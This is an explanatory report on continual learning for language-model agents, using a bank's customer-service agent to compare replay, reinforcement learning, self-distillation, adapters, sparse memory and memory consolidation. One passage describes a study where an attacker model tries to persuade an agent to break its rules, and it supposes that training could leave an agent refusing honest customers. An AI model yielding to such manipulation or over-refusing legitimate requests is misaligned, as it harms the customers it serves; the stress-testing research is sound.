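Stability and plasticity pull against each other when two tasks need different values of the same weight. Suppose that after learning A, the model has to learn a task C with loss (w₁ − 2)². No setting solves both. With the penalty k(w₁ − 1)², training ends at

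w₁ = (2 + k)/(1 + k)

With k = 1, w₁ is 1.5 and each task has a loss of 0.25. Raising k to 9 gives w₁ = 1.1, which almost preserves A but leaves a loss of 0.81 on C. A better algorithm can't remove this conflict. The model needs more weights, or information in its input about which task applies.

Kim and colleagues also found signs of the trade-off inside language models. They measured how clearly each model's internal features separated the categories in old and new tasks. Training methods that preserved this separation better for old tasks tended to gain less on new ones, with an average correlation of −0.74. The correlation was negative in all 150 combinations of model, grouping method and metric, though many of the combinations shared the same models and data.

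*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) counts a drop in performance as a failure of stability only if new learning damaged an ability that is still useful. Forgetting the old card rule therefore doesn't count once the bank has reversed it. Neither EWC nor replay distinguishes outdated rules from useful ones, so the bank would have to remove the old card cases from the replay data and would want to weaken EWC's penalty on changing the weights used for those cases.

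### When a network can no longer learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a model's ability to learn new things, unlike forgetting, which is the loss of abilities it already had. Retesting the model on old tasks would not detect this decline, so the bank would instead train a copy on something unfamiliar and check whether it learned more slowly than an earlier version had.

Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues brought wide attention to loss of plasticity with a 2024 article in *Nature*. Their earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that the loss was severe in networks that learned thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, uses gradient descent but regularly resets units that contribute little, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with.

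Those networks were much smaller than current language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied models closer to those in use, with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the tables that represent tokens. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how fast its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

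Larger models at first became better at learning Vietnamese, but every model eventually became worse. The decline started right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The changes were small, usually a few percent or less for the larger models' best improvements, so the study shows a gradual loss of efficiency rather than a sudden inability to learn. From these results, the researchers estimated when the decline begins:

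T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token training stages and P is the number of weights. A model ten times as large lasts almost seven times as long. With the unrounded exponent of 0.8269, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion weights and about 9 trillion for 7 billion weights.

These figures agree fairly well with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite. In that study, models with a billion weights did worse after fine-tuning if their original training had gone beyond 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent decline at that point. However, the formula comes from much smaller models, so its predictions for the largest ones are very uncertain.

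Three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together also lost plasticity, so switching between languages was not the only cause. The researchers checked whether growing weights, nearly inactive units or poorly functioning attention explained the decline, but none of these consistently matched it.

Forgetting is a more immediate danger for the bank than loss of plasticity. Training on a few hundred card cases can damage an old ability, whereas at 10 million tokens a month, the bank would need 15,000 years to train on 1.8 trillion tokens. Loss of plasticity could matter sooner if the model had already gone through very long training before the bank got it.

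### The Bosch maintenance study

Forgetting is a practical problem in factories. Bosch uses data from its machines to predict when they will need maintenance, and it regularly introduces new product configurations while earlier ones remain in production. The prediction models have to learn from each new configuration without getting worse at the earlier ones, but the machines produce too much data to keep all of it and retrain repeatedly. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on 25 configurations over five years.

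The study combined continual learning with robust optimization, which chooses decisions that still work if the predictions are somewhat wrong. It compared continual learning with plain fine-tuning, online learning, methods for adapting to new domains, and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning gave better predictions and lower maintenance costs, with cost-related indicators more than 40% below those of the alternatives. The advantage over separate models suggests that experience with one configuration helped with others.

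This is strong evidence that forgetting causes practical problems and that methods to limit it can help. In a later version of *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) also found large gains on Bosch data when they reconstructed old examples from the weights. They note that a factory may be unable to store its old data because of regulations, the limits of its existing systems or the volume of data.

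### Why these results only partly apply to language agents

Language models forget in the same way, because gradient descent on new data changes weights that old abilities use. The classifiers in many of these experiments choose from a fixed set of answers, and a maintenance model makes one kind of prediction, but an agent takes a series of actions, and its errors compound. If fine-tuning lowers an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 98%, its success rate on 20-step tasks falls from 82% to 67%.

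Bosch also has a definite list of configurations to retest, whereas a language model has more abilities than anyone can list. The bank uses some of them without realizing it, such as the ability to follow an instruction not to reveal a balance. One of the main challenges discussed at an October 2025 seminar of 23 researchers was how to efficiently measure what large general-purpose models forget, according to *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*.

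Language models also start with broad knowledge from their original training, so a new job may require smaller changes than it would in a network trained from scratch. *Continual Learning Exam* describes recent methods that use this knowledge by keeping the original model fixed and training only a small set of extra weights. An agent can also read written rules, so the bank can keep the ten-day rule in a note and reserve fine-tuning for skills that are hard to write down. Bosch has to change weights to teach its maintenance model about a new product because that model takes only sensor readings.

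## Methods for updating weights from experience

The bank might want its model's weights to hold the skill of telling a worried customer from a fraudster, because nobody can write that skill down as a rule. The bank then has to choose what to train on, how to calculate the updates and which weights to change. All three choices affect how much the model forgets.

### Why imitation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning

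The usual way to fine-tune a model is imitation. For example, a bank might collect good replies written by its staff and train the model to be more likely to produce them. Reinforcement learning instead uses replies that the model itself writes during training, which researchers call on-policy data.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on a language model with 3 billion weights. The researchers trained the model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the choice of software tools, then tested older abilities such as general knowledge and following instructions. Because training settings affect the result, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and older abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Imitation reached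 similar scores but damaged older abilities, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop.

The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. The researchers measured this distance as KL divergence. For a single prompt, it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) is the fine-tuned model's. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. It becomes large if the new model has nearly abandoned answers that the old one often gave.

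Suppose the bank's model can handle a lost card and a new address in three ways, two of which work. The staff who wrote the training examples happened to prefer calling the fraud team.

| Response | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the card, then change the address (works) | 40% | 72% | 5% |
| Change the address, then ask the fraud team to lift the block (works) | 10% | 18% | 85% |
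| Change the address, then order the card (fails) | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.51 | 1.42 |

Both trained models succeed 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewarded either working response, so the model trained that way still produces the first four times as often as the second. Imitation also trained the other model to copy a staff habit unrelated to success, and almost tripled the divergence.

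Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proved a version of this result under simplifying assumptions. With a pass-or-fail reward, reinforcement learning converges to the model closest to the original among those that always succeed. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well in their experiments.

One study tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting in a small image network that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. The researchers trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%, even when changes to important weights counted more, as they do in elastic weight consolidation.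 In the study's language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Imitation can also keep the divergence small. The researchers worked out which correct digit labels would change the image network's answers least, and training the network to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The bank could therefore reduce forgetting by choosing training examples close to what its model would already write.

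In another 2025 study, Lai and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than imitation because it also trains on wrong answers, making them less likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this with a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers. It preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like imitation. These results are good evidence that the advantage comes from on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates itself.

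The bank would still need a reliable score for each reply. The reinforcement learning method in the study also compares several attempts at the same prompt, but a real customer's request happens only once.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Often the bank has no score but does have a record of how a good adviser handled a case. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to turn such demonstrations into on-policy training. A model can usually follow an example in its context, so the version that has seen the example can teach the version that hasn't. For each request x and demonstration c, the method works as follows:

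1. The student, which sees only the request, writes its own response.
2. The teacher, which sees the request and the demonstration, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at each point in that response.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's, so that the teacher improves too.

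In symbols, training reduces

L(θ) = KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_φ(· | x, c))

where θ stands for the student's weights and φ for the teacher's. In practice, the researchers got better results with the two distributions swapped. A teacher with fixed weights taught the student less, and a teacher that copied every change in the student made training unstable.

The method assumes that the teacher is both good at the task and close to the original model. On a test of choosing software tools, a model with 7 billion weights succeeded 42% of the time without help and 100% of the time when given a demonstration. With the demonstration, its answers diverged from its original ones by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by imitation.

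The researchers then trained this model on three tasks separately. Before training, it averaged 65.5% on six tests of older abilities.

| Task | Before training | After imitation | After self-distillation | Older abilities after imitation | Older abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
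| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Some losses were larger than the averages. Training on chemistry by imitation reduced the instruction-following score from 74.3% to 35.3%. Self-distillation reduced it to 66.8%, a smaller drop that could still matter to a bank that relies on an instruction never to reveal a balance.

In the main test of continual learning, the researchers trained one model on three tasks in turn. With self-distillation, the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with imitation, its performance on each task fell as soon as training on the next began. The test covered only three tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that self-distillation still causes some forgetting.

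They also taught the model facts from articles about natural disasters in 2025. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after imitation. The original model scored 91% when software gave it the right article. A searchable note may therefore work just as well for facts like the ten-day block, if the agent finds it.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from context. On the chemistry task, it scored lower than imitation with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points higher with 7 billion weights and 7 points higher with 14 billion. If that trend continues, the method should suit the largest models, but the researchers did not test any. The student can also pick up odd habits from the teacher, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when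 it has been given no text.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used demonstrations that came from experts or were checked against known answers, and they leave learning from poor demonstrations and ordinary conversations to future work. The teacher can also be given information other than a demonstration. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher receives the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a user's complaint in much the same way, with modest gains in general helpfulness.

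### Low-rank adapters and sparse memory

Adapters limit the damage by training fewer weights. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two much smaller matrices to a frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Training A and B takes less memory than training W, and the bank can restore the original model by removing the adapter.

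An adapter has few trained weights, but it can change the model's responses on topics outside its training data. The product BA can change every entry of W, and whenever the adapter is loaded, it applies to every request. An adapter trained on requests about lost cards can therefore change how the model handles requests about foreign transfers.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to change only weights that the model uses for the new material. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a pool of a million memory slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, each of the layer's four lookup units picks the 32 slots whose keys match best and combines their values, so different topics can use different slots.

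Training every slot that a new fact used still caused a lot of forgetting, because some slots also help with grammar and other general tasks. The researchers wanted slots that the new text used often and other text used rarely. They scored each slot i as

score(i) = (c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) × log((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

where c(i) counts how often the new batch reads the slot, N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and nᵢ is how many of those batches read the slot. N was 1,000. A slot that receives 2% of the new batch's reads but also appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores 0.02 × log(1) = 0. One that receives 0.5% of the reads and appears in only 9 ordinary batches scores 0.005 × log(1,001/10), or 0.023. Training changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main experiment.

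The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, from several paraphrases of each. The researchers then measured how much its score had fallen on a separate set of questions:

- 89% after training all the weights;
- 71% after training with LoRA;
- 11% after training only the selected memory slots.

Sparse training learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. The comparison is not completely even, because the researchers used a different optimization algorithm for sparse training. When all methods used the same algorithm, sparse training still caused less forgetting, but by a smaller margin.

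That model had memory slots from the start of its training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that lack them, which would make the method more practical for a bank with an open model. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) compares the methods by training a Qwen model to answer medical exam questions. Before this training, the model answered about 26% of a set of trivia questions correctly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so higher perplexity is worse.

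| What training changed | Medical questions | Trivia questions | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 39.8% | 16.3% | 44% |
| LoRA adapter | 39.0% | 19.3% | 17% |
| Selected memory slots | 36.9% | 24.5% | About 2% |

The last row shows the version that learned the most among those using Lin and colleagues' scoring rule. It forgot very little but learned less than the other methods, so the bank might have to accept a weaker new skill to protect the old ones.

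Both studies tested models on factual questions. Lin and colleagues recognize that document search already handles such questions, and they hope sparse updates will eventually help agents learn skills such as coding. It is unclear whether skills divide into separate slots as neatly as facts do. For example, an agent may spot a fraudster using the same knowledge of language and people that it uses in every other conversation.

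### Models that write their own training data

Training on a single document often teaches a model little. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-weight model on questions about short passages, without the passages in its prompt. The model answered 32.7% correctly before training on each passage and only 33.5% afterward. If the bank fine-tuned its model on just the text of the colleague's correction, the model might also fail to use it.

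Their system, SEAL, has the model rewrite new information in a form that is easier to learn from. For the ten-day block, it might write that a customer who moved yesterday cannot get a new card today, or that an adviser should ask about missing cards before changing an address. The researchers call this material a self-edit. SEAL learns to write better ones through two nested loops:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five self-edits, each a list of implications.
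2. In the inner loop, the system trains a copy of the model on each self-edit, using LoRA.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. In the outer loop, the system picks the self-edit that led to the best answers and trains the model to write more like it.

After two rounds with 50 passages each, the researchers tested the system on new passages. The model learned each passage separately in one test and 200 passages together in another.

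| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's untrained self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With 200 passages, most of the gain came from having the model write implications. Learning to write better ones added only 2.8 points, so the bank could get much of the benefit without the compute-heavy outer loop.

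In a second experiment, the self-edits specified how to train on examples of an ARC-AGI puzzle, including how to rotate or flip the grids and what learning rate to use. SEAL's self-edits led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it was trained to write them. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because this kind of training could solve them.

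SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When the model learned eight passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell but did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that measures the effect of each self-edit and can reject or weaken the edit, though this protects only the abilities that the check measures.

SEAL also requires a lot of computation, because it has to train and test a model to score each self-edit. One evaluation takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 takes about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. It also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but a model that had misinterpreted the correction could write the same error into both the lesson and the test answers.

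### Models that learn while they run

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, did this with a model whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model measures how well it predicted them and takes a training step:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient over the last 1,000 tokens)

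Here W is the weights that can change, and η is the step size. W retains some information from the text after the text is out of reach of attention. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and a fixed layer next to each one preserves earlier knowledge.

Tandon and colleagues trained a model's starting weights to predict well after these updates, whereas ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without them. During training, they simulated the updates on each text and adjusted the starting weights to reduce the resulting errors. On 8,000-token texts, this method takes 3.4 times as long as training a standard model.

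With 3 billion weights, the model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it read the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at recalling details. It found a passkey in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. In a long session at the bank, it might retain the general course of a customer's case but lose her account number.

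This model discards its updates after each text. Saving them would not be enough to make it an expert, because it learns to predict text and has no measure of success. An update on the failed card order would make the model better at predicting that sequence of actions, including the mistake.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn et al., 2025) proposes that different parts of a model should learn at different speeds. It compares current models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past but cannot form new long-term memories. In a standard model, attention adapts to every token, while the other layers never change after training.

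Their design, Hope, adds layers that update at different intervals. Fast layers adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, and slow layers keep it longer. At the bank, a fast layer might adapt to the current customer and a slow one to problems that recur for months. If a fast layer loses something, the model may recover part of it from a slower one. Hope also learns how to change its own update rule. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on learning new languages, answering questions about new documents and handling long texts, but none of their tests involved an agent doing a job.

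In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) keep the whole model frozen and train a short set of keys and values, called a Cartridge. The model can load a Cartridge in place of the much larger set it would otherwise store for long documents.

To make a Cartridge, the model generates a large set of conversations by asking and answering its own questions about the documents. Training on these conversations then adjusts the Cartridge until the model's next-token probabilities nearly match those it gives with the documents in context. The conversations matter because training the Cartridge only to reproduce the documents let the model recite them perfectly but made it worse at answering other questions.

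Cartridges matched the quality of reading the documents directly on collections of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, while using 38.6 times less memory and letting a server produce 26.4 times as much text per second. An 8-billion-weight model translated Kalamang, a language with few speakers, better with a Cartridge made from a 484,000-token textbook than when it read the textbook's first 130,000 tokens directly.

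A Cartridge of the bank's policies could serve thousands of customers, and the bank could delete it without affecting the model. But the bank would have to retrain the Cartridge when a policy changed, and staff could not read it to check the card rule. The method also preserves what is in the documents, including errors, so to build expertise from experience, the agent would first need to write the right lessons into them.

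### How close the experiments come to real work

The bank needs a method that works with a leading model, over years of changing tasks, and with incomplete and sometimes wrong feedback. The main experiments fall well short of these conditions.

| Method | Largest language model in the tests | Longest series | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor* | 3 billion weights | One new task | Accurate pass or fail verdicts |
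| Self-distillation | 14 billion | Three tasks | Good demonstrations |
| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 pieces of documents | True statements and reliable documents |
| SEAL | 7 billion | Eight passages in turn | Passages with questions and known answers |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | 128,000 tokens of one text | The text itself |

All of these models are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Cursor's training of Composer shows that regular weight updates can work in a commercial product with noisy feedback, but this training requires far more data than the bank could collect.

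*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can learn from far fewer cases when it gets only one attempt at each. The system stores every attempt. While the agent keeps working, a separate process draws random batches of stored attempts, trains a LoRA adapter and loads the new version into the agent. Each attempt can contribute to many updates before the system discards it. To adjust for an attempt's age, the system compares how likely the current model and the earlier one are to produce the same response.

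Fallah and colleagues compared two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE++, with a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees written feedback. They also tested keeping earlier examples in the agent's context without changing its weights. The agent, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to follow complicated rules in its instructions while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker changed its approach as the agent improved. The agent faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and a program checked whether it had followed the rules.

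| How the agent learned | Success on groups it had not yet met | Success on all groups at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The results on new groups are the best evidence of learning, because the final scores include scenarios from training. They suggest that weight updates can teach a general skill from 100 cases or fewer. The bank's agent needs a similar skill when a fraudster presses it to skip a security check. With REINFORCE++, results improved as the system reused attempts for longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

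In-context learning might do better with a stronger model, since the 8-billion-weight agent gained almost nothing from its examples. The forgetting scores cover only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so they would not show whether an agent that got better at resisting manipulation also got worse at foreign transfers or started refusing honest customers. The feedback was also better than the bank could expect, because a program could check the rules after every conversation.

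## Combining lessons and sharing them across copies of an agent

The bank's agent can write a note about a failed card order within minutes, but training a skill into its model's weights takes many cases and can damage older abilities. Human memory seems to have a similar problem. A theory from 1995 explains why a learner may need one system that stores experiences quickly and another that generalizes slowly. Several designers of agent memory have borrowed from this theory.

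### Two learning systems in the brain

Much of the evidence comes from people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. A patient known as HM, described in 1957, had large parts of it removed on both sides in an operation. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts and events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but kept his older memories and his intelligence.

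*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, in a pattern that overlaps little with other memories. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most perception and thought, changes its connections only slightly each time. Later, including during sleep, the hippocampus reactivates the experience and the neocortex changes a little more. After enough repetitions, which can take 15 years or longer, the neocortex no longer needs the hippocampus for that memory.

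They used a small neural network to show why the neocortex should not simply learn faster. The network had already learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin is a bird and can fly. They then taught it that penguins are birds that swim but cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to treat other animals as swimmers that could not fly, and its answers about other birds got much worse. When they mixed the penguin in with the earlier facts, it learned more slowly but forgot almost nothing.

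Slow learning also averages out chance. A simple rule for one connection w is

Δw = ε(x − w)

where x is the value that the latest experience suggests and ε is the learning rate. With ε = 1, the connection reflects only the latest experience. If experiences are independent, ε = 0.1 makes w about as precise as an average of 19 cases, and ε = 0.01 as an average of 199. But at ε = 0.01, a single case moves w only 1% of the way. The bank needs the fast kind of learning to pick up the ten-day block from one failed order, and the slow kind to avoid treating a one-hour outage as a rule.

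According to the theory, features that many experiences share pass into the neocortex easily, while one-off details tend to fade unless the hippocampus reactivates them often. An agent designed the same way would need to keep rare local rules in its fast store.

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, found that too much of this transfer can make a learner worse at handling new cases. In their model, a slow "student" network learns from examples replayed from a "notebook". If the examples were perfectly predictable, more replay always improved the student's answers to new cases. If they were noisy, replay helped at first, then made those answers worse as the student learned the noise. If they were very unpredictable, any replay did harm. They propose that the brain transfers memories only as far as this helps with new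 situations. A learner could apply that rule by setting aside 10% to 20% of its examples and stopping replay when its errors on them start to rise. For the bank, that would mean more consolidation for card procedures than for loan defaults, which are less predictable.

### Consolidation, step by step

Most agent memory systems lack a slow process for learning in the model's weights. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes them as having a sophisticated fast store of episodes but no way to transfer its contents into the weights.

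An engineering version of the theory starts with quick notes and merges them periodically. Suppose ten copies of the bank's agent have written 300 notes in a week. Consolidation could then go as follows:

1. Select related episodes. The bank takes the week's notes about cards and any older notes the agents used, and sets some cases aside for testing.
2. Remove duplicates. Forty notes about failed orders become one with a count. If all forty came from the same outage, they count as one piece of evidence.
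3. Resolve conflicts. If one note puts the card first and another the address, the dates and error messages can help to establish whether the bank changed its rule.
4. Write a general lesson that states its conditions and links to the original records.
5. Test the lesson on the old cases it covers and on the cases set aside.
6. Release the new store and keep the old one as a backup.

In the early steps, it matters when lessons are merged and which ones are grouped together. In a simulated household, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that lessons built up batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than lessons drawn from all the records at once. Mixing different kinds of task in a batch made the lessons deteriorate faster. In their puzzle tests, a model needed 568 examples before its store covered all six types of puzzle, so a system that merges after every few cases will often combine things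 that don't belong together. Agents that could choose when to merge mostly kept the original records, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to merge every time.

*Use and Disuse* handles the fourth step by retelling the agent's actions in less detail each round, while keeping the knowledge from earlier rounds intact unless a later statement revises it. This should prevent the card rule from gradually losing its conditions, but it also means that a mistaken lesson remains until something contradicts it.

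*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) suggests keeping new memories in a temporary store and releasing them only after the system has verified them, removed duplicates and scored their importance. The survey leaves open how to guarantee that rare but safety-critical records are kept.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, trained a model to do the merging. A separate writer adds notes after each session without looking at the old ones. At regular intervals, the consolidator takes the new notes and any older ones the agent has recently retrieved, reads the original records where necessary, and writes a smaller set to replace them. Its reward for a set of notes S is

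r = U(S) + α[U(S) − average U(S with some notes hidden)]

where U is the agent's score on test tasks and α sets the weight of the second part. If hiding notes lowers the score, they were useful. If two notes repeat each other, hiding one changes little, so duplicates earn nothing extra.

The resulting agent succeeded at 41.1% of simulated science tasks, 7 percentage points more than with the best rival memory, while storing a twelfth as much. The consolidator also scored highest on household and web tasks without further training. It replaces old notes outright, which resembles the rewriting that did so much damage in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' tests. The consolidator may have done better because it had access to the original records and was trained on later success, though neither study compared the two approaches directly.

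### Moving lessons from text into weights

Written lessons take up room in the context window every time the agent uses them. Context distillation avoids this by training a model to act as if a text were in its context when it isn't. The loss is the same as in self-distillation from demonstrations, but the teacher is given a set of lessons instead of a demonstration.

Suppose the bank's model orders the card first 95% of the time with the card rule in its context, but only 40% of the time without it. The KL divergence of the student from the teacher is then 1.14. If training raises the student's 40% to 90%, the divergence falls to 0.02.

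In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied context distillation to lessons from a model's own attempts. The model wrote general lessons without seeing any correct answers, and the researchers joined them into long lists. They chose the list that helped most on separate problems, then trained a student model, using responses it generated itself, to match a fixed teacher model that could read the list.

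| Task | No lessons | Lessons in context | Distillation from the teacher's responses | Distillation from the student's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 8 billion weights | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, a navigation game, 1.7 billion | 6.3% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 4 billion | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

Training on the student's responses lowered scores on an instruction-following test by at most 0.6 points. The large gains over having no lessons are convincing. The advantage over keeping the lessons in context is less certain, because it amounts to seven of 128 games in Sokoban, the researchers picked the version of each model with the best test score, and training also exposed the student to additional problems.

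A fixed teacher was essential in Sokoban, where the score reached only 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student. Complete records of past attempts worked less well than general lessons, and lowered the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy in mathematics from 75.1% to 70.5%. The records covered problems that were not in the test, so this does not contradict the finding that records work well when the same cases return.

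The bank cannot repeat a customer's lost-card case so that a student can practice on it. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) addresses this by having the student branch off for only one step at a time, which requires no further interaction with the environment.

Distilled lessons can also clash with the text they came from. *When Context Returns* (2026) measures how often a model that answers correctly after distillation gets the answer wrong once the original text is back in its context. So the bank would have to test its model with and without the card rule in its notes. Another safeguard is to distill only lessons that have already proved useful. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026), a study of image generation, trains a version of the harness into the model only if that version improves results on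 tasks set aside for testing.

### Products that review past sessions

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced "dreaming" for its Managed Agents service on May 6, 2026. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a dream as a job that reviews one memory store and 1 to 100 of an agent's past sessions, merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. The job writes the result to a new store and leaves the original untouched, so a developer can inspect the new version and discard it if needed. It takes minutes to a few hours and costs the usual price for the tokens it uses.

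Replacing an entry with the latest value works when the bank reverses its card rule. It could do harm if the latest evidence comes from a temporary outage, so the bank should review the changes.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that dreaming can find mistakes and preferences that recur across several agents. Developers can review each change or let the system update the memory automatically. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, reported that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests. The announcement doesn't give the rates or the number of tasks, but a sixfold rise means the starting rate must have been below about 17%. The lessons included workarounds for file types and patterns in using particular tools, both of which are easy to write down and likely to come up again.

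Microsoft added a related feature to Foundry, its service for building agents. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes an optimizer, still in preview, that proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model based on records of live work, experts' comments and test results. Microsoft (2026) recommends connecting the optimizer to regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything that worked before.

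### What a thousand copies can learn

As soon as one copy of an agent has contributed a lesson, all the copies can load the same note or run on the same updated weights. People share lessons too, but each colleague has to read or hear them and then practice. Pooling also speeds up learning that needs many examples. A thousand similar banks would collect in 18 days the 500 cases that would take one bank 50 years.

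In December 2025, Patel predicted that continual learning would become the main source of progress once AI reached roughly human-level ability. He credits Beren Millidge with the suggestion that agents might do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a shared model, which would distill it in batches. Each agent would combine a common core of reasoning ability with knowledge for its own job.

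Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually, much as learning from context has kept improving since GPT-3. He thought an AI company would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning on the job could take another five to ten years. He expected competitors to copy each advance, so that no company would get far ahead.

He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. A simple calculation supports him. If a problem affects a share p of cases, the chance of meeting it at least once in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

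| Copies, with 1,000 cases each | Affects 1 case in 100 | Affects 1 in 10,000 | Affects 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost certain | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain |

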